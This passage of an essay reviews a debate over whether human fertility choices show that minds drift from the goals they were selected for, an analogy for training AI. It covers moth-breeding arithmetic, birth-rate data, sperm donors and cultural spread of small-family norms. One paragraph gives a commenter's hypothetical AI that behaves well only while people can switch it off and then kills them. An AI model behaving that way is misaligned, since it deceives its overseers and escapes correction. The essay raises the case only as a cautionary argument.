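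Cannell attributes much of the first success to large populations. Individuals may err in different directions, but their errors average out across a population, so it can be well aligned even when almost none of its members are. He accepts that this protection would disappear if the first AI to pass some threshold quickly took over the world. He compares this to a single medieval person gaining control of everything by magic, and puts the probability that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at 50 to 90 per cent. He regards the remaining risk as high, but considers such an AI takeover unlikely for other reasons.

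Averaging only helps with errors that differ between individuals. If people in a city all like sugar more than is good for them, adding more people doesn't make the city's average diet healthier. AI systems trained in similar ways could share errors too, and then having many of them would offer little protection.

### Whether evolution has a goal at all

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had changed position but had not adopted Cannell's. TekhneMakre now doubted that it made sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no utility function. A utility function here means a ranking of possible long-run futures, held by something that plans how to bring about the better ones.

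TekhneMakre compared evolution with a program that searches for computer chip layouts that reduce delays. The program does optimise, since it reliably finds very fast chips, but it has no preferences about what happens to the chips afterwards or about the rest of the world. Humans do have goals for the wider world, such as a flourishing civilisation, and AI researchers hope to pass these goals on to AI systems.

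TekhneMakre therefore proposed two terms. An agent is "values-misaligned" with the agent that made it if it pursues goals that undermine its maker's. It is "selection-misaligned" with a process that selected it for one thing if it tries to achieve another. Humans can't be values-misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no values, but TekhneMakre still considers them selection-misaligned with the lineage that produced them.

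Cannell rejected the claim that evolution lacks a utility function. He said that programmers write evolutionary algorithms that optimise something, and that any process that keeps pushing the world in one direction has that direction as its utility function. The disagreement is largely about what "utility function" means. TekhneMakre's narrower definition is useful because it stops people from thinking of evolution as someone who could be disappointed in us. It doesn't affect the weak conclusion from the previous section, because inner misalignment, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term, requires only that a search selects for one measure and its product pursues another.

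### Selection without a constant target

Sotala begins by doubting that selection optimised humans for a single measure. The argument from evolution usually starts by claiming that it did, and that the measure was inclusive fitness. He thinks this is a misleading shorthand, because selection favours particular traits, and which ones it favours keeps changing.

His first example is the peppered moth in England. Most of these moths were once light-coloured, which hid them from birds. When factories blackened some cities with soot, dark moths were harder to see and became more common there. When the air grew cleaner, the light ones returned. In terms of traits, selection favoured light colouring, then dark, then light again.

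Selection can also reverse without any outside change. Sotala cites a textbook's example of bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin helps them by killing competitors. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it do better. When the toxin is gone, the antidote is useless too, and bacteria that stop making it spread in turn. The population then has no defence against the toxin, so a strain that makes both can invade again.

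Sotala also points out that average fitness can fall while selection operates, as it does with TekhneMakre's harmful allele. In his textbook example, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Eventually every plant is a tree, with less energy left for fruit than the original bushes had. He uses this to question whether it makes sense to say that selection optimises fitness at all.

### The moth breeder

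Sotala's main argument is a calculation in which he imagines breeding moths for light colour. One gene affects their colour, with a light allele B1 and a dark allele B2. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two copies of B1, 48 have one copy of each and 16 have two copies of B2. He lets a moth breed if it looks light enough. All of the B1B1 moths qualify, as do three quarters of the B1B2 moths and half of the B2B2 moths, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 gene copies.

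| Genotype | Moths | Moths that breed | B1 copies passed on | B2 copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The moths started with 120 copies of B1 and 80 of B2. The fitness of each allele is the number of copies passed on for each copy at the start:

B1: 5,400 / 120 = 45

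B2: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

B1 therefore rises from 60 per cent of the copies to 67.5 per cent (5,400 of 8,000). As B1 becomes more common, a larger share of the moths will be light enough to breed, so the population's average fitness will rise.

Sotala thinks it would be odd to say he was optimising the moths for fitness. He was optimising them for lightness. The figures 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly he favoured the light allele over the dark one, and if he had preferred dark moths, B2 would have had the higher fitness. The equations would be the same if birds had removed the moths, so he thinks we should describe natural selection in the same way.

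This way of understanding fitness is older than the debate about AI. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. Philosophers of biology have a related dispute about how to define natural selection. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, contrasts definitions that require differences in fitness with ones that require a trait to have a causal effect.

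### Traits are not drawn from a hat

The best reply to Sotala came from a commenter who accepted most of his facts about evolution. The commenter said that the same equations describe selection by the breeder and by the birds, but that the order of cause and effect is reversed. The breeder could draw "light" or "dark" from a hat and then arrange for moths of that colour to breed. In the wild, the surroundings come first and determine which colour helps a moth survive and reproduce.

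The difference would show in a sooty town. The breeder would go on choosing light moths, while the birds would start eating the light ones, so dark moths would spread. Someone who thought natural selection was optimising for lightness would predict the wrong colour there, but someone who asked which colour would help moths survive and reproduce would be right in both places. Similarly, the best tactics in the board game Go depend on the opponent, but players are always trying to win.

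Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, similarly describe adaptation as a process of modification directed, or nearly so, towards traits that increase individual fitness. They say this directedness produces the fit between organisms and their environments. That fit would be hard to explain if selection picked traits at random, as Sotala says it does.

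Sotala replied that the bacteria are a harder case than Go, because selection sometimes favours a trait and sometimes its exact opposite. He compared this to rewarding a Go program for winning and then, once it wins consistently, for losing. But the toxin is a means of reproducing, as a tactic is a means of winning at Go. In each phase of the cycle, bacteria spread if they leave more descendants than their competitors.

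In the comments on Sotala's essay, a LessWrong reader also objected that nothing could select for inclusive fitness *instead of* particular traits, because selecting for fitness means favouring whichever traits raise it at the time. If so, "selection favours fitness" and "selection favours these traits" describe the same process, and the claim that evolution selects for fitness still holds. But Sotala is still right that we should look at the traits to learn what a mind will pursue. Tooby and Cosmides recommended much the same thing in 1990.

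### Old desires and new actions

Sotala also argues that people still want what selection made them want. They enjoy sex, want children and want to look after them, and selection favoured each of these desires along with many others, such as the desire to make art. People have always had ways to limit their families, including infanticide and neglect, and have always weighed children against other things. He thinks people who decide to have fewer children today are acting on the same mixture of desires in new circumstances. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values, and nothing else, would keep caring about them as it became more capable.

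Another reader wondered whether any observation could count against Sotala's claim that people kept the desires selection favoured. If selection favoured people with two eyes, it is no surprise that people have two eyes. But the claim could have been false, because people's surroundings have changed enormously and their desires could have changed with them. Still, it implies only that an AI might keep whatever its training gave it, which might not be what its developers intended.

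The commenter who objected to the moth argument made this point with an imaginary AI that wants to make tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it keeps them happy so that they let it make some squiggles. Once they can no longer switch it off, it kills them and makes squiggles. Its goal never changed, so anyone who had seen it behave well would be wrong to find the stability of its goals reassuring.

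The commenter also argued that some desires are much more likely than others to produce new behaviour. Blinking is at one extreme, because the urge and the action are almost the same thing. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other, because they don't specify any particular action and people have to work out how to satisfy them. For most of history nobody could do much about smallpox, and an observer would have seen no sign of a desire to eradicate diseases. Then people learned how diseases spread, mass-produced vaccines, set up international organisations and eradicated smallpox. People had always feared death and cared about others, and new knowledge and abilities, rather than a newly evolved desire, led them to act in unprecedented ways.

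Sotala agreed that behaviour can change in this way but denied that it amounts to a sharp left turn. He argued that people in the distant past, told of a group who had found a magic that could destroy a disease for ever, might wonder why the group bothered to help strangers but would understand the motive, just as we can follow the motives of characters in Homer. He thinks an AI whose behaviour changed as human behaviour has would generally do things we were happy with.

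This is reassuring only if we judge the change by human desires. An ancestor would recognise the wish to be free of smallpox because they shared it. If we judge by inclusive fitness, a familiar motive does not guarantee a good result, since the desire for sex is also familiar and now often leads to no children. In the comparison with AI, the developers are in the position of the selection process, not the ancestor.

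One critic argued this point with the example of sperm donors, some of whom have hundreds of children. The critic estimated that an ordinary reader who doesn't donate is knowingly giving up more than 10,000 per cent extra fitness, even though donating would require almost no sacrifice. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured donating to them. That is a good explanation of why men don't donate, but accepting it means conceding that people can know how to increase their fitness enormously and have no wish to do it.

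In the comments, Sotala separated two versions of the argument he had been attacking. He agreed with the weaker one, that a goal that served some purpose in one environment may stop serving it in another, so we can't assume an AI will keep doing what its training was meant to achieve. He rejected the stronger one, that the human case gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from the intended goal that it is practically unrecognisable. The commenter replied that the weaker version was the whole argument and was enough to cause concern.

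Sotala thinks falling birth rates matter less than the fact that most people still want children and work hard to have them. Birth rates have also been falling for only a short time by evolutionary standards, and he isn't sure the decline will continue.

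## What falling birth rates and other reproductive choices show

In 2023, Sotala wasn't sure that birth rates would keep falling, but so far they have in much of the world. Demographers usually measure them by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if birth rates at each age stayed at current levels. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, more than half of all countries are now below that.

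Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that fertility in the world as a whole has probably fallen below replacement too, and that the fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. According to Qazinform's news report on the paper, *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate that the world needs a fertility rate of about 2.20 to replace itself, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. The UN projected 2.23 for 2026, but Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick get 2.19 at most after adjusting for recent birth registrations. They accept that such a small difference from the replacement rate could be measurement error.

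UN projections seem too high for some countries. According to *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the UN expected over a million births in Turkey in 2026, but the national statistics office counted only 895,374 in 2025.

| Place | Year | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|
| World (UN projection) | 2026 | 2.23 |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 |
| Turkey | 2025 | 1.42 |
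| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 |
| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 |
| South Korea | 2025 | 0.80 |
| Seoul | 2025 | 0.63 |

The South Korean figures are official and appear in The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). At a rate of 0.8, a hundred young adults, half of them women, would have 40 children and 16 grandchildren. But the Korean rate is rising. It was 0.75 in 2024, and The Korea Times' *Births up 13% in August to highest in 7 years* (2026) gives 0.87 for August 2026, after 26 consecutive months of rising births. The article attributes the rebound to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes towards having children. Allele frequencies can't change much in two years, so people with nearly the same gene pool must be responding to different circumstances.

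National birth rates don't show whether people behave as if maximising their fitness, because a fall that affects everyone equally leaves allele frequencies unchanged. To test this, researchers have to compare people who have small families with similar people who have large ones, and see who eventually has more descendants.

### Children wanted and children born

Birth rates are also an unreliable guide to what people want. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that many people in rich countries have fewer children than they would like. Those who expect to invest heavily in education tend to have their first child late. They may also spend longer looking for a suitable partner, while a woman's ability to conceive declines. In the past, couples who had more children than they intended offset some of these shortfalls, but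 effective birth control has made such couples less common.

Suppose that 100 women each want two children. If 20 have only one and another 20 have an unplanned third, the average is still 2. If better contraception then cuts unplanned third children from 20 to two, the average falls to 1.82, although nobody wants a smaller family than before.

Surveys suggest that such shortfalls are common. In a 2025 UN Population Fund survey of 14 countries, including South Korea, about one person in five had not had, or did not expect to have, the number of children they wanted. Far fewer people seem to want no children than birth rates might suggest. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. He counts the other 78 per cent as having or wanting children, though some of them may have been undecided.

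This supports his claim that the desire for children has survived. But most people who want children want only a few. Shortfalls can explain why a country where people want two children each averages 1.8, but not why people who could raise six want two.

### Wealth and family size

If people behaved as if maximising their fitness, we would expect those with the most resources to have the most children. In 1986 Daniel Vining called the failure of this prediction the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. As Liu and Lummaa (2013) summarise his challenge, high-status families did not turn their greater resources into more children. Vining was writing about societies during or after the demographic transition, the historical fall in death rates and then birth rates.

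*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* found that men's status correlated positively with their reproductive success, but it left out industrial societies. *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* reports that wealthy and high-status people typically have more children than others before the demographic transition and fewer during and after it. Neither pattern is universal. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that many studies find wealth has no effect on fertility or a negative one, especially where people depend on markets. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction*, which covers 23 nations, finds that a higher income weakens the tendency for people in crowded places to have fewer children, more so for men than for women.

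Kaplan and colleagues attribute the reversal to a change in the form of wealth. Among foragers, wealth was mostly food. A well-fed mother conceived again sooner, so extra food led to extra children without any decision on her part. Money and land have no such effect on ovulation. Foragers' children also needed years of learning before they could feed themselves, and selection favoured parents who adjusted their help to how much the child would gain from learning. Education greatly raises earnings in modern labour markets, so parents spend more on each child and have fewer. On this account, rich parents still respond to the old cues, but the result no longer maximises their fitness.

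### Could small families pay off later?

A defender of the as-if claim could answer that parents with few children are giving up children now for more descendants later. If wealth and education pass from one generation to the next, a small, prosperous family might eventually have more descendants than a large, poor one, for example by surviving a famine or war that kills most of the poor. Several theorists have built models in which this happens. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies of whether low fertility could be adaptive in the long run were theoretical and did not examine what people did.

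In *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, Collins distinguishes two trade-offs. Having more children may leave each child with less education and money, and it may also lead each to have fewer children of their own. Having fewer children works as a long-run reproductive strategy only if the second trade-off holds, because the extra investment in each child must eventually produce more descendants.

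If the couple who could raise six children had all six, and each went on to have 1.8 children, the couple would have 10.8 grandchildren. If they had only one child, this effect would have to be large enough for that child to have about eleven children. The advantage could instead build up over several generations, but the only child would still eventually need six times as many descendants as each of the six would have had.

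Kaplan, Lancaster and two colleagues used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test in 1995 whether having a small family is a long-run strategy for leaving more descendants. If it were, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren. Instead, men with more children had more grandchildren, even at the largest family sizes. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they didn't have enough children to make up for there being fewer of them.

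Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, criticise the Albuquerque study for recruiting men opportunistically and for following only one generation of offspring. They used records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and traced their registered descendants to the end of 2009. The people in this original group had an average of 1.7 children, or 2.3 among those who had any, while their own parents had averaged 3.2.

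Simply counting descendants would treat a retired grandson and a newborn great-granddaughter alike, although only one of them is likely to have more children. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect, given their age, sex and number of children so far. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. Suppose that a woman has two grandchildren who can each expect another half a child on average, and three great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Her estimated fitness is then

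2 × ¼ × 0.5 + 3 × ⅛ × 1.8 = 0.925

if her own children are too old to have more.

The correlation between this measure and the number of children someone had was 0.84. People with more children had higher estimated fitness, with no peak at a moderate family size and no sign of levelling off. This was true for people born into both higher- and lower-status families. Large families did not reduce the survival, marriage or fertility of grandchildren or great-grandchildren.

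Small families improved descendants' social position. People whose parents had one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people whose parents had seven or more. Their incomes were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. The benefits were largest in families that already had high status, and some reached the parents' great-grandchildren.

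But these advantages faded quickly. The size of the parents' family accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the cohort members, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren. Building up status for many generations before turning it into descendants could work only if the advantage lasted much longer.

Goodman and colleagues conclude that people may well limit their family size to give their children a better chance of social success, but that doing so reduces the parents' long-run fitness. This result fits Kaplan's view that selection gave people a desire for wealth and status, which used to lead to descendants.

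The study estimates each descendant's future children from the Swedish average for people of the same age, sex and number of children, so it would miss any tendency for descendants of small families to have more children than average after 2009. Sweden also had no famine or invasion in this period, so the study can't rule out an advantage for small families that appears only in a catastrophe. Such an advantage would have to be very large, though. If one lineage had three times as many members as another, a disaster would have to kill two thirds of the larger one and nobody in the smaller one just to make them equal.

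The timing of births complicates the comparison between social classes. The cohort's lower-status families had their first child at an average age of 25.8, compared with 27.2 in higher-status families. By 2009 the lower-status families had more great-grandchildren, but only because they had reached that generation sooner. Having children earlier helps a lineage when the population is growing, but not when it is shrinking. If each generation is 80 per cent as large as the one before, a lineage with four generations in a century shrinks to 41 per cent of its starting size, while one with three shrinks only to 51 per cent.

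The evidence is strongly against the idea that small families are a long-run fitness strategy, at least in Sweden and Albuquerque. In both places, a couple who chose to have fewer children than they could have raised reduced their expected number of descendants.

### Contraception and infanticide

Sotala points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception, and quotes examples from *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about one child in five. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Ayoreo women often had several brief affairs before settling into a stable relationship, and often buried children from these affairs soon after birth.

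These cases don't show that the parents were failing to maximise their fitness. An Ache mother had to carry her youngest child through dangerous forest and watch it constantly. She might have lost that child if she had tried to raise another baby. A young Ayoreo woman without a settled partner might have raised more children over her lifetime by waiting. Nobody can tell from the figures alone whether killing a newborn raised or lowered a parent's fitness, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise.

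A newborn dies if nobody looks after it, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. Parents also had to want to keep the child, and they weighed that desire against their own safety and the needs of other children. This supports Sotala's view that people have long had several competing desires and that contraception did not create the competition.

Contraception may still have changed how many children people have. Parents who considered infanticide had a living baby in front of them, which could arouse their affection, whereas a couple who use contraception never meet the child. If people evolved to become attached to babies more reliably than to want them beforehand, contraception prevents a situation in which the desire to care for a child would have been strongest. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain how the same desires could lead to far fewer children.

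Using contraception can be consistent with maximising fitness. A woman who takes the pill for two years between births may be giving both children a better chance of survival. The Swedish results suggest that a woman in a rich country who uses it to stop at one child lowers her fitness. Both cases show that a woman can want sex without wanting a child from it. Someone who wanted only descendants would have sex while avoiding pregnancy only as a means to something else, such as keeping a partner.

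### Small forager families

Sotala also argues that foragers prefer smaller families than farmers do, because young children are a burden to people on the move but can work on a farm. He draws on Robin Hanson's suggestion that rising wealth is making people live more like foragers again. If so, small families in modern cities are what evolved desires produce in such conditions, rather than a sign that those desires have malfunctioned.

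The evidence that foragers had small families is mixed. An influential 1988 comparison by Campbell and Wood, discussed by Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993), found no significant difference in average fertility among foragers, people who cultivate garden plots and farmers. Women in populations that do not deliberately limit family size have about six births on average, so even if foragers had one or two fewer than farmers, they still had far more children than people in modern cities such as Seoul.

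Foragers' restraint also had a different effect from that of parents in Seoul. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes how !Kung mothers in the Kalahari Desert carry their children for longer where there are more predators, and so conceive again later. A longer gap between births may have increased the number of children who survived there. Parents in Seoul don't face that danger, and having another child is very unlikely to cause the first to die. Sotala could be right that both sets of parents are weighing the same desires, but the !Kung mothers may be doing about as well as a fitness maximiser could, while the parents in Seoul probably are not.

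### Sperm donors

A man with two children who fathered ten more by donating sperm would have six times as many children. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre uses the small number of eager donors as evidence about people's goals. This is among the best evidence available, because having only one or two children can reflect a lack of money, time or a partner, whereas donating sperm takes little time or money and no partner.

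Some men have no doubt never considered donating sperm, and clinics limit who can donate and how often. But a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would look for chances to donate, just as someone who wants money looks for a better-paid job.

Cannell and TekhneMakre both cite the few compulsive sperm donors as people who do pursue fitness. One example is Cline, a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm to treat patients. Such men certainly have high fitness, but their motives are less certain. A man might enjoy being in demand, want to help childless couples, or like the thought of having hundreds of children without caring about alleles.

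Inclusive fitness can help distinguish these motives. A donor who wanted to spread his genes should also want his brother to donate, since the extra nieces and nephews would also carry some of his genes. If he cared only about his own donations, his goal would be narrower. Either way, such men show that a human mind can have a goal close to fitness, and their rarity suggests that selection did not make such a goal normal.

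### Fertility treatment

People who have trouble conceiving may spend their savings on treatment and go through injections, minor surgery and repeated disappointment to have one child. They can have sex without treatment, and their appointments often leave them too busy to enjoy the other supposed benefits of a childless life. As Sotala says, their behaviour is good evidence that people want children for their own sake.

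Fertility treatment is weaker evidence that people want to pass on their genes than that they want children. Many couples try with their own eggs and sperm before considering a donor's, which suggests that a genetic connection matters to them. But some go on to use donor eggs or sperm, so one partner raises a child they are not genetically related to. Others adopt. Someone who cared only about fitness would have no reason to do either, and might do better by using the money to help a brother or sister have another child.

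Successful fertility treatment with a couple's own eggs and sperm increases their fitness by giving them a child they wouldn't otherwise have had. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that assisted conception may also keep alleles for poor fertility in the population, since people who would once have been childless can now pass them on.

### Do large families run in families?

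Selection could eventually reverse the fall in birth rates. People with large families contribute more than their share of the next generation. If their children also have large families, whether because of their genes or their upbringing, average family size will rise.

Researchers have long disagreed about how strongly family size runs in families. In the mid-twentieth century, Kantner and Potter's *The Relationship of Family Size in Two Successive Generations* examined the conclusion of several earlier studies that the size of the family people grow up in is an important influence on how many children they have. In a post on Econlib, a commentator summarising twin and kinship studies, rather than reporting a new one, claims that heredity accounts for all or almost all of the resemblance between relatives. Even if this is right, the resemblance could still be slight.

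In the Swedish cohort, people whose parents had seven or more children had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people whose parents had one or two, after adjusting for social position and several other factors. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so there may have been no difference.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist reviewed a wider range of evidence in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014) and found that the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes is substantial and has grown over time. In their model, average fertility rises over the generations if children partly inherit their parents' family size. But it can stay low if new ways of life with small families keep appearing and attract people whose parents had large ones.

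Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, added the inheritance of fertility to the UN's population model. The UN assumes that fertility in countries that have completed the demographic transition tends towards a stable long-run level. In their version, fertility in those countries rises instead, and the world population ends up larger than the UN forecasts. Birth rates in most countries with very low fertility have not yet followed this pattern. This isn't strong evidence against the model, because selection takes generations and may be weaker than the forces now reducing birth rates.

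### A population with two kinds of family

A simple example shows how much depends on inheritance. Suppose that 5 per cent of people belong to a group whose members average four children, and everyone else averages 1.5. People marry within their own group, and both groups have children at the same age. If *p* is the large-family group's share of one generation and all its children stay in it, its share of the next is

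*p*′ = 4*p* / [4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*)]

If only half of its children stay and the rest adopt the majority's habits, the numerator falls from 4*p* to 2*p*. The denominator doesn't change, because those who leave still belong to the next generation.

| Generations later | Share if all children stay | Average number of children | Share if half the children stay | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
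| 0 | 5% | 1.63 | 5% | 1.63 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.81 | 6% | 1.65 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.18 | 7% | 1.69 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.75 | 9% | 1.72 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 4.00 | 17% | 1.93 |

If all the children stay, the group makes up about half the population after three generations, and the population is growing again. If half leave, the group's share rises slowly and levels off at 20 per cent. The average is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.0 children, still just below replacement, so the population would go on shrinking even though selection had favoured large families throughout.

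A small group increases its share of the population only if the number of children who stay in it, per member, is more than the majority's 1.5. If its members average four children, more than 37.5 per cent of the children must stay. If fewer stay, the group eventually disappears despite its large families. If three quarters stay, it levels off at 60 per cent of the population.

Neither version is a forecast, because groups differ in when they have children, their members marry outsiders, the majority's habits may change, and people who leave may keep some of their parents' wish for a large family. But the example shows why high fertility in some families doesn't guarantee a recovery. The result depends on whether their children adopt small-family habits faster than the large families can replace those who leave, which is a matter of culture as much as genes.

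### Current selection on genes

Researchers can look for genetic change more directly by asking which traits are associated with having more children. Goodman and colleagues report that one of the most consistent findings is selection for having a first child earlier, in both traditional and modern populations. They also mention a study of American women that found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure. Most of this work uses number of children as a measure of long-run fitness, and the Swedish results suggest that this is reasonable in modern societies. But these associations don't change the gene pool unless people's differences in the traits are partly genetic.

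Kong and colleagues tested this in Iceland in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017). They gave people a score based on many alleles that are each slightly more common in those who stay in education longer. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the effect was stronger in women. It remained after the researchers adjusted for how much education people had received. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

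At that rate, the average score would take about a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. That is fast for evolution but far too slow to have much effect on birth rates in the next few decades. The score includes only part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic influence could be declining two or three times as fast. Cultural change could also alter or reverse the pattern long before a thousand years have passed, for example if universities made it easier for students to have children.

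Selection has not stopped, and it may eventually make larger families more common. People would then behave somewhat more like fitness maximisers again, but not necessarily because they wanted to pass on their genes. Selection favours any heritable trait that leads to more children in present conditions, which might be an earlier wish to settle down, a stronger longing for babies, less interest in long degrees or more carelessness with contraception. It might also be the deliberate wish for descendants that Cannell thinks could spread. But a strong longing for babies, which many people already have, would spread just as well if it led to the same number of children.

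## How culture changes what people aim at

In the example of the two kinds of family, the outcome depended on how many children kept their parents' habits. Alleles pass only from parent to child, but a preference for small families can also pass between friends, from a teacher to a class, or from a television serial to millions of viewers. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, and later the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, therefore treat culture as a second inheritance system. An idea can spread without births, so it can become common even if the people who hold it have fewer children.

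### Copying successful people

People usually benefit from copying others. A young hunter learns faster from the best hunter in the camp than by trial and error. But he can't tell which habits make the man successful, so he may copy his arrows, his early starts and his prayers. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others look up to, and conformist bias is the tendency to copy the majority. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, explains that these biases evolved because they help people learn useful things quickly. But they can also lead people to copy a successful person's habits that had nothing to do with the success.

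Boyd and Richerson think this disadvantage matters more in modern economies. Most people can become parents, but many compete for a few prominent positions, such as running a company. Those who put off having children may be more likely to win these positions, which make them more visible to everyone else. A teacher who spent her twenties at university meets hundreds of pupils, far more than any parent raises. Pupils who admire her may copy her long education and later find they have time for only one child, although they never set out to have a small family.

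The biologist Richard Dawkins described ideas in similar terms in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. In one of his examples, an allele that made its carriers celibate would normally disappear, but the idea that priests should be celibate could spread if priests without families had more time to persuade people. Boyd and Richerson's approach requires only that people become more like those they learn from, so culture doesn't have to come in units that people copy as exactly as cells copy DNA.

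### When a small-family norm spreads

Unlike an allele, a norm can gain converts, so a norm that lowers fertility can spread if its converts outnumber the followers it loses to missing births. Suppose 100 people who follow the old norm leave 100 children, 100 who follow the new one leave 60, and children start out with their parents' norm. The new norm then loses 40 followers per generation, so it spreads if more than 40 other people adopt it, after subtracting those who abandon it.

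Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, use a version of this rule to explain why birth rates tend to fall after death rates do. In their simplest model, a few people with a small-family norm join a stable population with a large-family norm. The new norm spreads if

β(1 − *d*/*F*) > *d*(1 − *S*/*F*)

where *d* is the yearly death rate, and *F* and *S* are the birth rates that large-family and small-family people would have if there were plenty of room. β measures how much more often contact between the two converts someone to the small-family norm than away from it. The left side is the number of converts per follower per year, and the right side is the number of births lost.

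The table shows what happens if *F* is 0.1, *S* is 0.05 and β is 0.02.

| Per 1,000 followers of the new norm, each year | Average life of 25 years | Average life of 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Births if they had followed the old norm | 40 | 12.5 |
| Births under the new norm | 20 | 6.25 |
| Births lost | 20 | 6.25 |
| Converts gained | 12 | 17.5 |
| Result | the norm dies out | the norm spreads |

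In a stable population, births equal deaths, so when people live long there are few births, and a norm that halves births loses few potential followers. The longer-lived population is also larger, so each follower meets more people to convert. In more detailed simulations, Wodarz and colleagues found that fertility could fall substantially within one to three generations.

The result depends on the assumption that people with small families have more influence. Wodarz and colleagues suggest that these people attract imitators because they put more of their resources into wealth and status. Colleran points out that cultural models typically work only if high-status people have fewer children, but don't explain why those people began having fewer. Kaplan's account of education, described in the previous section, is one possible explanation.

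Human behavioural ecologists, who see copying as one way of finding a good strategy, could reply that if prosperous parents have small families, their example is useful evidence that having fewer children leads to more descendants in the long run. Colleran concedes that the two approaches often make the same predictions about individuals. But the Swedish and Albuquerque studies found that smaller families did not lead to more descendants, so people there who copied them were not copying a strategy that raised their fitness.

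The cultural account also helps explain why some groups still have large families in countries where most people have small ones. Colleran's example is the Old Order Anabaptists, who include the Amish. They live in the United States but keep apart from most of its culture, so their children meet fewer people who might convert them.

### Brazilian soap operas

People who influence each other often have similar schooling, jobs and incomes, so it is hard to tell whether an idea changed how many children they had or their shared circumstances did. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) separated these explanations by studying the spread of television in Brazil.

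The television network Rede Globo began broadcasting in 1965 and reached different parts of Brazil in different years. Most Brazilians watched its evening serials, or novelas. The researchers examined 115 novelas shown between 1965 and 1999, and found that 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had only one. Real Brazilian women had far more children, although the country's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 births per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal.

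La Ferrara and her colleagues asked whether births fell when an area began to receive Globo's signal. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), which quotes the published results, coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. The signal accounts for only about 7 per cent of the overall fall in fertility.

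Globo might have expanded first into areas where birth rates were already falling. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea's 2008 version of *Soap Operas and Fertility* reports that births did not decline before the signal arrived, and that coverage in neighbouring areas made no difference. Governments also granted broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that the network's expansion followed trends in births.

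A second network, which showed imported programmes from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on fertility. This suggests that Globo didn't reduce births simply by giving couples something else to do in the evening. Its effect was stronger among women close in age to that year's main characters, and in years after novelas about people rising in society. Viewers also seem to have identified with the characters. In areas with the Globo signal, there was a 33 per cent chance that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 per cent elsewhere.

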